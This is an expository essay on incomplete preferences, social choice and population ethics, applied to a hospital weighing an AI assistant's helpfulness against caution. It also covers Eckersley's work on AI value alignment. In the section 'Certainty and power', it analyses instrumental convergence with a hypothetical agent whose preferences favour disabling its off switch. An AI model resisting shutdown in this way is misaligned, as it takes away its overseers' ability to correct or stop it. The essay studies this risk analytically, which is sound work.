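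3. A function that turns averages into averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.
4. If somebody gains and nobody loses, society cannot be worse off, so no weight needs to be negative.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out Harsanyi's approach, because Arrow's independence condition relates a rule's results for different combinations of individual preferences, whereas Harsanyi considered only one combination at a time.

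The theorem does not determine the weights, so the hospital still has to choose them. A weighted sum also ignores how evenly people share the benefits. With equal weights, an option that gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing ties with one that gives each of them 5. Sen criticizes utilitarianism in general for this, and critics of Harsanyi have long questioned whether the theorem is compatible with fairness.

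### Harsanyi without completeness

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) allows both individuals and society to have incomplete preferences, and represents the preferences of each by a set of utility functions. The result is simplest when only society's preferences are incomplete. Society's utility functions are then weighted sums of the individual functions, and the weights come from a convex set, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members.

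This is Sen's method. If the patients' representative cares only about helpfulness and the safety officer only about caution, the hospital's convex set is a range of values of w. The Pareto rule uses the widest range, and a utilitarian sum uses a single value. Any other ordering that follows unanimous preferences and satisfies the axioms for lotteries must also come from a range of weights.

The general theorem also applies when individuals leave some pairs of options unranked. Society then follows unanimous preferences if and only if each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of individual functions, one from each person's set.

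Suppose the representative and the officer each care about both criteria but are unsure of the weights. The representative accepts any w from 0.35 to 0.60, and the officer any w from 0.20 to 0.45. Mixing one weight from each range gives a weight between 0.20 and 0.60, so the hospital must stay between those values. If it uses that whole range, it ranks the six pairs on which they agree. But it may also adopt w = 0.42 alone, which gives it a complete ranking even though neither of them has one.

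The choice of functions can depend on the choice of weights. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, society has two utility functions. One gives the second person a quarter of the weight and uses one of that person's functions, while the other gives the same person three quarters of the weight and uses a different function. Separate lists of acceptable weights and acceptable functions cannot describe this pairing.

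The result also depends on society following unanimous preferences, not only unanimous indifference. If society just has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility functions may add one of a person's utility functions and subtract another. Danan and colleagues give an example in which no two different lotteries leave both people indifferent, so this weaker condition does not restrict society at all.

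The theorem's one technical condition is that the set of all weighted sums of individual functions must be *closed*, meaning that it contains every function that its members approach in the limit. Danan and colleagues give an example where this fails. Society's function assigns the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 to four outcomes. With weights of 9 and 10 on two people, and a suitable function from the second person's set, the weighted sum is about 1, −0.95, 1 and −1.05. With weights of 99 and 100, it is about 1, −0.995, 1 and −1.005. Larger weights bring the sum arbitrarily close to society's function, but no weights match it exactly, even though society follows every unanimous preference.

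Such cases need not affect the hospital, because the condition can always be met when a finite number of functions can describe each person's preferences. For the representative and the officer, the functions at the two ends of a weight range are enough. The condition can also be met if everyone agrees, clearly enough, that some lottery is better than another.

### When everyone is undecided

Danan and colleagues' theorem limits which functions society may use, but does not require it to use any particular one. If the representative and the officer both accepted every weight from 0.30 to 0.45, neither could rank B against C. The hospital could still adopt w = 0.42 and put B above C. This would not contradict a unanimous preference, since they have none about this pair, but it would discard weights that both consider reasonable.

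Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a dual of the Pareto principle to prevent this. It requires that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, society does not either. In the example, neither person finds B at least as good as C, or C at least as good as B, so the hospital must leave the pair unranked.

Kurata and Nakamura proved that the dual principle holds exactly when, for *every* way of choosing one utility function from each person's set, some social function is a weighted sum of the chosen functions. Their theorem assumes that some outcome is strictly better than another under all the functions, as B is better than D at every weight. To see why the condition implies the principle, suppose nobody finds p at least as good as q. Then each person's set contains a function that gives q a higher value than p. Some social function is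 a weighted sum of these functions and also gives q a higher value, so society does not find p at least as good as q.

The other direction uses geometry:

1. Suppose there is a choice of individual functions from which no social function can be built. Treat each function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and therefore as a point in space.
2. The weighted sums of the chosen functions form a cone, a set of points that spreads out from the origin. The social functions form another cone, and the two meet only at the origin.
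3. A flat surface through the origin can therefore separate them. This surface corresponds to a list of numbers, λ, one for each outcome. Multiplying λ by a function outcome by outcome and adding up gives a positive result for each chosen individual function, and zero or less for every social function.
4. After shifting each function so that its values add up to zero, one can add a constant to λ without changing these results. A large enough constant makes every entry positive, and dividing by the total turns λ into a lottery p.
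5. Let q be the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance. Each chosen function ranks p above q, so nobody finds q at least as good as p. But every social function ranks q at least as high as p, so society does, which violates the dual principle.

The ordinary and dual principles complement each other, and Kurata and Nakamura also studied a weaker condition than either:

| Condition on society | What it requires of the utility functions |
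|---|---|
| Never reverse a unanimous strict preference | At least one social function comes from at least one combination of individual functions |
| Follow unanimous preferences (Pareto) | Every social function comes from some combination |
| Find p at least as good as q only if somebody does (dual) | Every combination leads to some social function |

In the earlier case, the representative accepts weights from 0.35 to 0.60 and the officer accepts weights from 0.20 to 0.45. The ordinary principle requires the hospital's weights to stay between 0.20 and 0.60. The dual principle requires them to include every weight from 0.35 to 0.45, the range both people accept. A hospital that satisfies both principles ranks between six and eight pairs, and never ranks B against C or A against D.

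The dual principle also avoids the cycle that Sakamoto found with the scholars, artisans and artists. Sakamoto's condition required society to rank one allocation above another if two people preferred it and the third could not compare the two. In that case, the dual principle only rules out ranking the other allocation at least as high, so society can leave the pair unranked.

However, the dual principle protects only indecision that people share. Suppose the representative accepted weights from 0.55 to 0.70 and the officer from 0.20 to 0.30. The ranges no longer overlap, and 0.42 lies between them. The hospital could adopt 0.42 as its only weight, rank every pair and satisfy both principles. It can therefore settle on an exact compromise when its members firmly disagree, but not when they have the same doubts. This is defensible if the aim is to respect what people agree on, since shared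 doubt is a kind of agreement. It is harder to defend if gaps in the ranking are meant to record conflict.

### When people disagree about probabilities

All these results assume that everyone knows the chances of each outcome. If people disagree about the chances, following unanimous preferences can be a mistake. Suppose the hospital currently uses B, and the developers offer an update that will make the assistant behave like either A or C, but nobody knows which. The representative, who cares only about helpfulness, thinks A is 90% likely. The officer, who cares only about caution, thinks C is 90% likely.

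The representative expects a helpfulness score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, compared with 7 under B. The officer expects a caution score of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, compared with 6, so both want the update. But if the two criteria count equally, B has a total of 13, while A and C each have 12, so the update will leave the hospital worse off whatever happens. The two people agree only because they have opposite expectations, which economists call *spurious unanimity*.

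Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, showed that this problem is general. If people hold different beliefs and society must have complete preferences based on a single set of probabilities, following every unanimous preference leads to dictatorship.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model that allows gaps in a person's ranking of plans. The person has one utility function but a set of plausible probabilities, and ranks one plan at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon for such preferences. Society's utility function is again a weighted sum, but every probability that society considers plausible must also be plausible to each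 person with a positive weight.

To see why, suppose that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. If the officer has positive weight, society must accept every bet on the officer's two outcomes that the officer would accept, because nobody else objects. It could not do so if it considered plausible a probability that the officer rules out. The same is true of everyone else with positive weight.

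If the representative considered chances of A from 40% to 90% plausible, and the officer chances from 10% to 60%, the hospital could give weight to both and use only chances from 40% to 60%. If their ranges did not overlap, it would have to ignore one of the two people. A similar condition determines whether people can gain by betting against each other. When total resources are certain, they have no reason to bet if at least one set of probabilities is plausible to all of them.

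Nakamura shows that the problem is worse when plausibility comes in degrees. In this model, each set of probabilities has an allowance, which is zero for the most plausible set and larger for less plausible ones. A person finds one plan at least as good as another if, under every set of probabilities, its expected utility falls short of the other's by no more than that set's allowance. Such preferences need not be transitive, so they are not always partial orderings.

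Even this flexibility does not help, because everyone can have a positive weight only if at least one set of probabilities is *most* plausible to all of them. Suppose the representative's most plausible chance of A is exactly 50%, the officer's is exactly 51%, and both consider nearby values almost as plausible. Their views are practically the same, but a hospital that follows all their unanimous preferences must give one of them no weight.

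The remaining option is to follow unanimous preferences less often. Kurata and Nakamura report that Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon also studied a weaker Pareto principle, under which each of society's plausible probabilities must be a weighted average of individual ones, possibly with all the weight on one person. In the update example, the hospital could then use any chance of A from 10% to 90%. If it counted helpfulness and caution equally, it would reject the update at all of these values, although both the representative and the officer want it.

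## When ethical requirements form a cycle

Arrow's theorem assumes that one person's welfare cannot be compared with another's, and the usual remedy is to allow such comparisons, as a range of weights does. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out that this leads to a different impossibility. With such comparisons, one can state principles about which populations are better, but some sets of plausible principles are inconsistent.

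The contradiction takes the form of a cycle. Suppose the principles require world w₁ to be no better than w₂, w₂ to be no better than w₃, and so on up to wₙ, and also require wₙ to be no better than w₁. Then all the worlds must be equally good. If one principle also requires a world in the cycle to be strictly worse than the next, no complete ranking can satisfy all the principles.

### Four principles about populations

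The best-known examples descend from the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Gustaf Arrhenius has since developed a series of more rigorous versions, one of which uses only four principles:

- *Quality*: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.
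- *Dominance addition*: making everyone in a population better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

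Suppose that a life at level 100 is excellent, that a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Suppose also that 1,000 people at level 100 are enough for the quality principle, and that a million worse-off people are enough for inequality aversion. (If not, larger numbers would be.)

| World | Population | Compared with the world above |
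|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1,000 people at 100 | – |
| w₂ | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| w₃ | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| w₄ | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

The last three rows together imply that w₄ is better than w₁, but the quality principle requires w₁ to be at least as good as w₄. Thomas gives a general proof with the same steps in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Without the quality principle, the other three principles lead to what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living.

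### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers what such cycles mean for AI systems that make decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates doctors' time. Any complete ranking built into the system must violate one of the principles. Eckersley therefore suggests that the system should leave some comparisons open, and proves that it must leave open at least two of those in the cycle:

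1. Suppose an ordering ranks every neighbouring pair in the cycle as the principles require. Going once round the cycle, transitivity makes some world better than itself, because one step is strict. This is impossible.
2. Suppose the ordering leaves just one pair unranked, say wₙ and w₁, and meets all the other requirements. Then w₁ is no better than w₂, w₂ is no better than w₃, and so on up to wₙ. By transitivity, w₁ is no better than wₙ, so the ordering ranks the pair after all.
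3. The ordering must therefore leave at least two pairs unranked.

Eckersley's own proof uses only "no better than", which would hold if all the worlds were tied, so the strict step is needed to rule out such a tie.

Two gaps are always enough, because they cut the cycle into two chains, but they also leave every world in one chain unranked against every world in the other. Suppose the first chain runs from a up to b and the second from c up to d, with b unranked against c and d unranked against a. Take any world x in the first chain and any world y in the second. If x were no better than y, then a would be no better than d. If y were no better than x, then c would be no better than b. Either way, the ordering would rank a pair we assumed was unranked.

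If one chain has k of the n worlds, the ordering leaves k × (n − k) pairs unranked. With four worlds, that is three or four of the six pairs. With 100 worlds, it is between 99 and 2,500 pairs.

### Spreading the doubt over complete rankings

Eckersley's second approach assumes that one complete ranking may be correct but that nobody knows which. The system then assigns a probability to each possible ranking. Let pᵢ be the probability that the correct ranking violates the i-th requirement in the cycle:

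1. If a ranking meets the first n − 1 requirements, it violates the last one.
2. The last requirement can therefore hold only if an earlier one fails, so 1 − pₙ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁.
3. Moving pₙ to the other side gives p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1.
4. If n probabilities add up to at least 1, they cannot all be below 1/n.

For the four worlds, some principle must fail with probability at least 1/4. The system can achieve exactly 1/4 by giving equal probability to four rankings, each of which starts the cycle at a different world.

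| Ranking, from worst to best | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | Quality |
| w₂, w₃, w₄, w₁ | Dominance addition |
| w₃, w₄, w₁, w₂ | Inequality aversion |
| w₄, w₁, w₂, w₃ | Egalitarian dominance |

So nobody can consistently be 80% confident in each of the four principles. Someone who is certain of egalitarian dominance, and 90% confident in each of dominance addition and inequality aversion, must think it at least 80% likely that the quality principle fails. A machine-learning model that compares worlds two at a time might still assign 90% to each of the four requirements. Eckersley notes that such outputs would not be probabilities over rankings, and that a system acting on them would have intransitive preferences.

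The bound becomes weaker as cycles get longer. In a cycle of 100 steps, each step could have a 99% chance of being right even though at least one is certainly wrong. But a long cycle usually applies the same few principles repeatedly. If it uses only four, at least one of the four has a probability of at least 1/4 of failing somewhere in the cycle.

### Whether a gap satisfies a principle

Eckersley calls a principle "uncertainly satisfied" when it requires one world to be at least as good as another but the ordering leaves the two unranked. Taken literally, though, the principle is false of that pair. This matters because Arrhenius's 1999 impossibility theorem assumes only a partial ordering, so leaving worlds unranked does not avoid the impossibility.

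That theorem also does not assume dominance addition, which egalitarians can reject because the added people may be much worse off than everyone else. It uses two other principles instead. One is that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives. The other is that lifting one person from a slightly bad life to a barely good one cannot make up for reducing enough people from excellent lives to barely good ones. Together with egalitarian dominance and versions of the quality principle and inequality aversion, these two principles produce a cyclic ranking of five worlds.

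Leaving gaps therefore works only if one is willing to weaken "at least as good as" to "not worse than". Arrhenius usually states dominance addition in this weaker form already. But Thomas shows that weakening that principle alone does not help, because the other three still imply that w₁ is better than w₂, as expected from the two-gap theorem.

Under the weaker quality principle, no population of barely worthwhile lives is better than w₁. This still rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not imply that w₁ is better than w₄, which most people would want to say. Weakening egalitarian dominance is hardest to accept, because everyone in w₄ is better off than anyone in w₃.

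Parfit preferred to keep w₁ above w₄ and put the gaps elsewhere. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* compares a world where some people are at level 101 and others at 95 with a world where everyone is at 99. The second world is more equal and has more total welfare, but the best things in life are slightly worse there. Parfit suggested that these values conflict and that neither world is better. A long series of such gaps would block the path from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones.

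This works only if the steps are small. In the four-world cycle, on Parfit's view, w₂ is better than w₁, w₁ is better than w₄, and w₄ is better than w₃. So w₂ is better than w₃, however many badly off people the change would help. That contradicts even the weaker form of inequality aversion.

Arrhenius also doubts that the values conflict. A life could contain sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of such suffering that the life as a whole was barely worth living. The best things in it would be just as good as those in an excellent life. If Parfit's gaps cannot rule out the Repugnant Conclusion for lives like these, they cannot rule it out for dull lives either, because a world of dull lives that are all slightly better for the people living them would be better still, by egalitarian dominance.

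### Broome's neutral level

The gaps that are easiest to accept in the four-world cycle are those between w₁ and w₂ and between w₁ and w₄, since both principles involved remain plausible in their weaker form. A theory by John Broome produces exactly these gaps. It starts from the common intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself over a wide range of levels of welfare. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) illustrates this intuition with the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

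The small-improvement test shows that "neutral" cannot mean "exactly as good as before". Adding someone at level 10 is better than adding the same person at level 1, so the two additions cannot both leave the world exactly as good as it was.

Broome concludes that there is only one neutral level, ν, but that it is vague where it lies. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, states the theory as a formula. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the welfare levels of everyone who ever lives, the value of a world is

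(h₁ − ν) + (h₂ − ν) + … + (hₙ − ν).

One world is definitely better than another only if it has a higher value at every admissible ν. As with a range of weights, only the ends of the range need checking. If ν could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, for example, it is enough to compare the worlds at ν = 0 and ν = 10.

| World | Value at ν = 0 | Value at ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| w₂ | 1,101,000 | −8,909,000 |
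| w₃ | 2,002,000 | −8,008,000 |
| w₄ | 3,003,000 | −7,007,000 |

At both 0 and 10, w₄ beats w₃ and w₃ beats w₂. But w₁ comes last at 0 and first at 10, so it is unranked against the other three. The theory therefore leaves only two pairs in the cycle unranked, as many as Eckersley's theorem requires.

The vagueness also reduces a problem with any exact level above zero. If ν were exactly 10, adding ten people at level 5 would lower the value of the world by 50, while adding one person with a miserable life at −10 would lower it by only 20, so adding the miserable person would be better. Philosophers call this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. At ν = 0 the order is reversed, so a range from 0 to 10 leaves the two additions unranked. Bykvist (2007) describes this appeal to vagueness as Broome's response to the choice between the repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

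### Gaps that swallow losses

The gaps are a problem because they also appear in cases that seem easy. In a review of Broome's *Weighing Lives*, Cullity (2005) compares two small worlds. In the first, four people have welfare levels of 10, 10, 5 and 5. In the second, the first two people still have 10, the third has only 1, and the fourth never exists. The second world is better for nobody and worse for the third person, and both its total and its average welfare are lower.

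When ν is 0, the first world is better, with a score of 30 against 21. When ν is 10, it is worse, with −10 against −9, so the theory cannot rank the two. Broome calls this *greedy neutrality* because a change in population that seemed neutral can cancel out a real loss.

Adding more people can keep larger losses from making a world worse overall. In an example from Rabinowicz, Adam and Eve fall from levels 30 and 40 to 3 each, while 100 new people come into existence at level 3. If ν may be anywhere from 1 to 3, the new world is better at ν = 1 (204 against 68) and worse at ν = 3 (0 against 64).

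Climate change could have the same structure. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that it will cause about 7 million deaths a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario. It will also change how many people are ever born, and Broome expects that change to be large. If those extra or missing lives fall within the vague range, climate change might not be definitely bad overall. In *Cost-benefit analysis and population*, Broome (2000) had already called the implications of this kind of neutrality "incredible".

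Rabinowicz defends the view that adding people is neutral, but interprets neutrality as incommensurability instead of vagueness. If "neutral" means only "neither better nor worse", a neutral change may still affect the overall comparison. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but the theory remains just as unhelpful about climate change. Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory has the same problem, and Broome agrees.

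The gaps disappear when two worlds contain the same number of people, because ν cancels out and the theory ranks the worlds by total welfare. It can therefore compare two treatments for the same patients, provided that neither affects who is born later. But many public decisions do affect who is born. Broome observes that people saved by safer roads often go on to have children, so their descendants' welfare can far exceed their own.

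Narrowing the range reduces the greediness but brings back the original problem. If ν could be no higher than 2, w₄ would be definitely better than w₁, as in the Repugnant Conclusion. Cullity reports that Broome settles for the least implausible compromise on the width of the range. No compromise removes the problem entirely, because smaller differences in welfare produce the same pattern within a narrower range.

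### Accepting an unwelcome conclusion

The alternative is to give up one principle completely. Setting ν at exactly 0 gives total utilitarianism, which ranks every pair but implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, have defended this view. The conclusion that seems absurd concerns populations far larger than anyone will ever have to choose between, whereas the gaps in Broome's theory affect decisions about roads and the climate.

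Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into an AI system while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. That disagreement is a reason for caution, but leaving gaps in the ordering is also an ethical choice. If the ordering leaves open whether it is bad for Adam and Eve to lose most of their welfare, it reflects a view that many people would reject.

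Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not resolve the conflict either. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces the principle that rules it out with a weaker one and still derives a contradiction. Another of Arrhenius's theorems, reconstructed by Thomas, shows that plausible principles lead to a *Very Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, it would be better to have all the terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living. Total utilitarians must accept this conclusion too.

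Others, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, suggest that "better than" is not transitive. All the judgements in a cycle could then be true together. But if each option is worse than some other option, a rule that permits only options at least as good as every alternative forbids them all. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) also argues that one can reconstruct the population paradoxes without assuming transitivity.

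### Certainty and power

Eckersley draws a further lesson about powerful AI systems. Many researchers worry about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals give an agent the same reasons to gain power. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, other agents might get in its way, so it may have reason to disable them. Eckersley suspects that this danger depends on certainty about goals, and proposes two conjectures:

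- The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that a powerful agent with a certain and open-ended objective, of which more is always better, will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that a powerful agent with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

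Neither conjecture has a proof. Eckersley supports them with the usual argument for instrumental convergence and an analogy to politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. People who doubt that they know the best outcome seem more willing to let others pursue their own aims.

The first conjecture needs the qualifier "almost all" because an agent could be certain that its objective is to preserve everyone else's freedom. Eckersley excludes objectives finely tuned to protect all other agents, and doubts that anyone could define one properly. The restriction to open-ended objectives is also disputable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep gathering resources to make sure it had counted correctly. Eckersley thinks designers could probably prevent this, for example by slightly penalizing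 extra actions.

The exception in the second conjecture may cover most of the cases that matter. Suppose an agent cares about helpfulness and caution and refuses to trade one against the other. If disabling its off switch would raise its expected helpfulness score from 7 to 8 and its expected caution score from 6 to 7, disabling the switch dominates leaving it alone. The agent's ordering ranks this pair even though it has gaps elsewhere. People who can switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it might have, which is why the argument for instrumental convergence seemed so general.

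An agent that is uncertain which objective is right has a stronger reason to leave people in control if it expects to learn the answer from them, because disabling them would remove its source of information. It loses this reason if the outcomes are truly incommensurable, because people then have no answer to teach it.

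## Choosing when no option is best

An agent may have to act even when nobody can tell it how to fill the gaps in its ordering. The hospital, for example, has four maximal settings under the Pareto rule (A, B, C and E), and restricting the weight on helpfulness to between 0.30 and 0.45 still leaves two, B and C. The hospital needs another rule to choose from a shortlist.

### Rules for a shortlist

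Sen's rule is to choose any maximal option, so it permits the hospital to choose E.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in the 1970s. Under *E-admissibility*, an option is acceptable only if it is optimal under at least one admissible way of settling the conflict, which here means at least one weight. (The E stands for expected utility, not setting E.) If every weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 is admissible, C has the highest total below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and A above 0.6. Setting E never has the highest total, because B beats it at every weight above 0.2 and C beats it at every weight below 0.6.

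People who disagree about the weight could therefore agree that E is the wrong choice, although they would not agree on what to choose instead. Sen's rule still allows E because it compares settings two at a time, and no single setting beats E at every weight.

Truman Bewley, whose model of choice under uncertainty also allows gaps, added an *inertia assumption*: people keep what they have unless an alternative is definitely better. This makes behaviour stable, but the outcome depends on the starting point, so whoever picks the first setting in effect makes the decision. Under the Pareto rule, a hospital that starts with A and another that starts with C would both keep them, even if their staff agreed on every score.

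| Rule | All weights admissible | Weights from 0.30 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal setting (Sen) | A, B, C or E | B or C |
| Optimal at some weight (Levi) | A, B or C | B or C |
| Keep the current setting unless another is better (Bewley), starting from E | E | B or C |

The opposite of inertia is to accept a change whenever at least one admissible weight supports it. Economists call such preferences *justifiable*. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) notes that Bewley's preferences and justifiable preferences each satisfy at least completeness or transitivity. Bewley's are transitive but incomplete, while justifiable preferences are complete but need not be transitive. In the hospital's case, a weight of 0.1 justifies replacing B with E, and a weight of 0.7 justifies replacing E with D. After both changes, the hospital has D, which is worse than B on both criteria.

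Choosing at random can limit the hospital's expected loss. Suppose the right weight is somewhere between 0.30 and 0.45. At 0.30, choosing B instead of C loses 0.5 points of weighted score. At 0.45, choosing C instead of B loses 0.25. If the hospital picks B with a probability of one in three, and C otherwise, its expected loss is never more than about 0.17. This calculation depends heavily on the ends of the range, so it means little if they are arbitrary.

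By the same figures, learning the exact weight could save the hospital at most 0.5 points, which may not justify a long survey of patients. There may also be no exact weight for the survey to find.

The hospital could instead let a person choose, as some designs for AI systems do. This settles the choice only if that person has a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who must state a preference between options they cannot compare may look less than fully rational even when they are fully rational. It therefore helps to let the person answer "I can't rank these". If someone must decide anyway, the hospital can act on the decision without treating it as evidence that one setting is better.

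### Whether averages count in a single choice

A coin toss between B and C averages 5.5 for helpfulness and 7 for caution. E scores 5 and 6.5, so the coin toss is better on average on both criteria. If no weight makes an option optimal, some lottery over the other options has a higher average on every criterion. Once the hospital counts lotteries among its options, E is no longer maximal, and Sen's rule and Levi's rule agree.

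The averages clearly matter if the hospital is choosing for a hundred similar wards. It can use B in fifty and C in the other fifty, and on average the wards will do better on both criteria than if they all used E. But if the hospital chooses only once, it gets either B, which is less cautious than E, or C, which is less helpful than E.

The meaning of the scores then becomes important. If they are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they already describe attitudes to a single gamble. In that case, both the safety officer and the patients' representative would prefer an even chance of B or C to E for certain. Choosing E would go against both their preferences, even if the choice is made only once.

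But if the officer's scores record only an order, E's caution score could also be 7.5, since that still lies between B's 6 and C's 8. The coin toss would then be less cautious than E on average, and E would be the best setting at any weight between 1/3 and 3/7. The case against E therefore depends on the sizes of the differences, which the Pareto rule doesn't use.

The hospital might also have a goal that no weighted sum of these scores can express. For example, it might want the most helpful setting with a caution score of at least 6.5. Only C and E qualify, and E is more helpful, so the hospital has a good reason to choose E. The coin toss meets the limit on average but breaks it half the time, so its averages are not a reason to reject E.

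Another defence of E is that it is not worse than either result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a principle that supports this reasoning. *Statewise Maximality* permits a person not to disprefer a gamble if it cannot lead to an outcome they disprefer. They set it beside *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires people to prefer a gamble that gives them the same chances of better outcomes. Stochastic Dominance does not rule out E, because neither B nor C is better than E. But the two principles can conflict. Let B-plus be a version of B with slightly higher scores on both criteria, and suppose the hospital must choose between two gambles on the same coin:

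| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A-plus | B-plus |
| Second | B | A |

Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are unranked, so Statewise Maximality permits the second gamble. But the first gamble gives an even chance of A-plus or B-plus, while the second gives an even chance of A or B, which are worse versions of the same settings. It is hard to believe that the second gamble could be reasonable just because of which side of the coin each setting is assigned to. Anyone who defends E only by comparing results one side of the coin at a time must also accept that the second gamble is permissible. The other two defences, that the scores are only an order or that caution has a minimum, do not imply this.

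### A trade that ends below the start

The hospital faces a further problem if it has to make several choices in a row. Philosophers have used this problem to argue, against Aumann, that a rational agent cannot have gaps in its preferences. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept for free.

Suppose the hospital has A-plus, the slightly improved version of A. A supplier offers to replace it with B, and the hospital accepts because B is not worse than A-plus. The supplier then offers to replace B with A, and the hospital accepts because A is not worse than B. The hospital now has A, which is worse than A-plus on both criteria. If it decides on each offer by tossing a coin, it makes both trades a quarter of the time. The woman who turned down a banking job on Monday and took it for less on Tuesday suffered the same kind of loss,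 but she did not expect the second offer, whereas the hospital knows both offers in advance.

Ruth Chang described a series of this kind in 1997. It does not force the hospital to lose anything, since declining either offer would also be consistent with its preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory in this way, argues that gaps are irrational all the same. The first part of the argument has six steps:

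1. A gap survives small changes. A-plus is better than A, but B is unranked against both.
2. It is irrational to end up knowingly with A when one could have kept A-plus for free.
3. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
4. Only the options still available should affect a choice. When the hospital has B, A-plus is gone and A is not worse than B, so accepting A is not irrational.
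5. If the hospital makes both trades, the irrational one must therefore be the first.
6. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. So the first trade is irrational even if the hospital goes on to refuse A.

Under the resulting rule of precaution, a decision-maker should not give up an option if doing so could lead to something worse but not to anything better. A hospital that follows the rule keeps A-plus and avoids the supplier's first scheme.

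Gustafsson then describes a longer scheme in which the rule itself causes a loss. It adds two settings. A-mid scores 9.1 and 3.1, which puts it between A-plus and A, and B-minus is slightly worse than B on both criteria. All three versions of A are unranked against both versions of B. The supplier makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the hospital accepts one.

| Offer | If the hospital accepts | If it declines |
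|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A-mid | It hears offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A | It hears offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | It hears offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B-minus | It keeps A-plus |

The hospital works out what to do by starting with the last offer:

- At offer 4, B-minus and A-plus are unranked, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, declining could therefore lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. The rule of precaution tells the hospital to accept B.
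- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between A and B, which are unranked. It might choose either.
- At offer 1, declining could therefore lead to A, which is worse than A-mid, and could not lead to anything better than A-mid. The rule tells the hospital to accept A-mid.

So the hospital gives up A-plus for a worse version of the same setting, although it could have kept A-plus by declining every offer. Gustafsson adds the premise that rational preferences must not force an agent into irrational conduct in any possible situation, however unlikely. It follows that preferences with gaps are irrational.

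Each premise is open to question, but steps 4 and 6 matter most. Under step 6, the hospital is wrong to exchange A-plus for B even if it is certain that it will refuse A afterwards. In the longer scheme, the hospital's preferences allow it to decline all four offers. Only the rule of precaution prevents this, and the hospital has no reason to follow that rule if it can trust itself not to make the bad trade later.

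### Remembering what one gave up

An agent with gaps can gain that trust by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down, a policy Thornley (2023) proposes in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. Under this policy, a hospital that has given up A-plus for B will refuse A. The policy also protects it from every other money pump that exploits gaps.

Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its later choices:

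1. Suppose the agent turned down x and now faces a choice between y and z. The policy rules out y, because y is worse than x.
2. The policy could require a choice against the agent's preferences only if z were worse than y.
3. By transitivity, z would then be worse than x too.
4. Every result of turning down x would therefore have been worse than x. The agent would have foreseen this and kept x.

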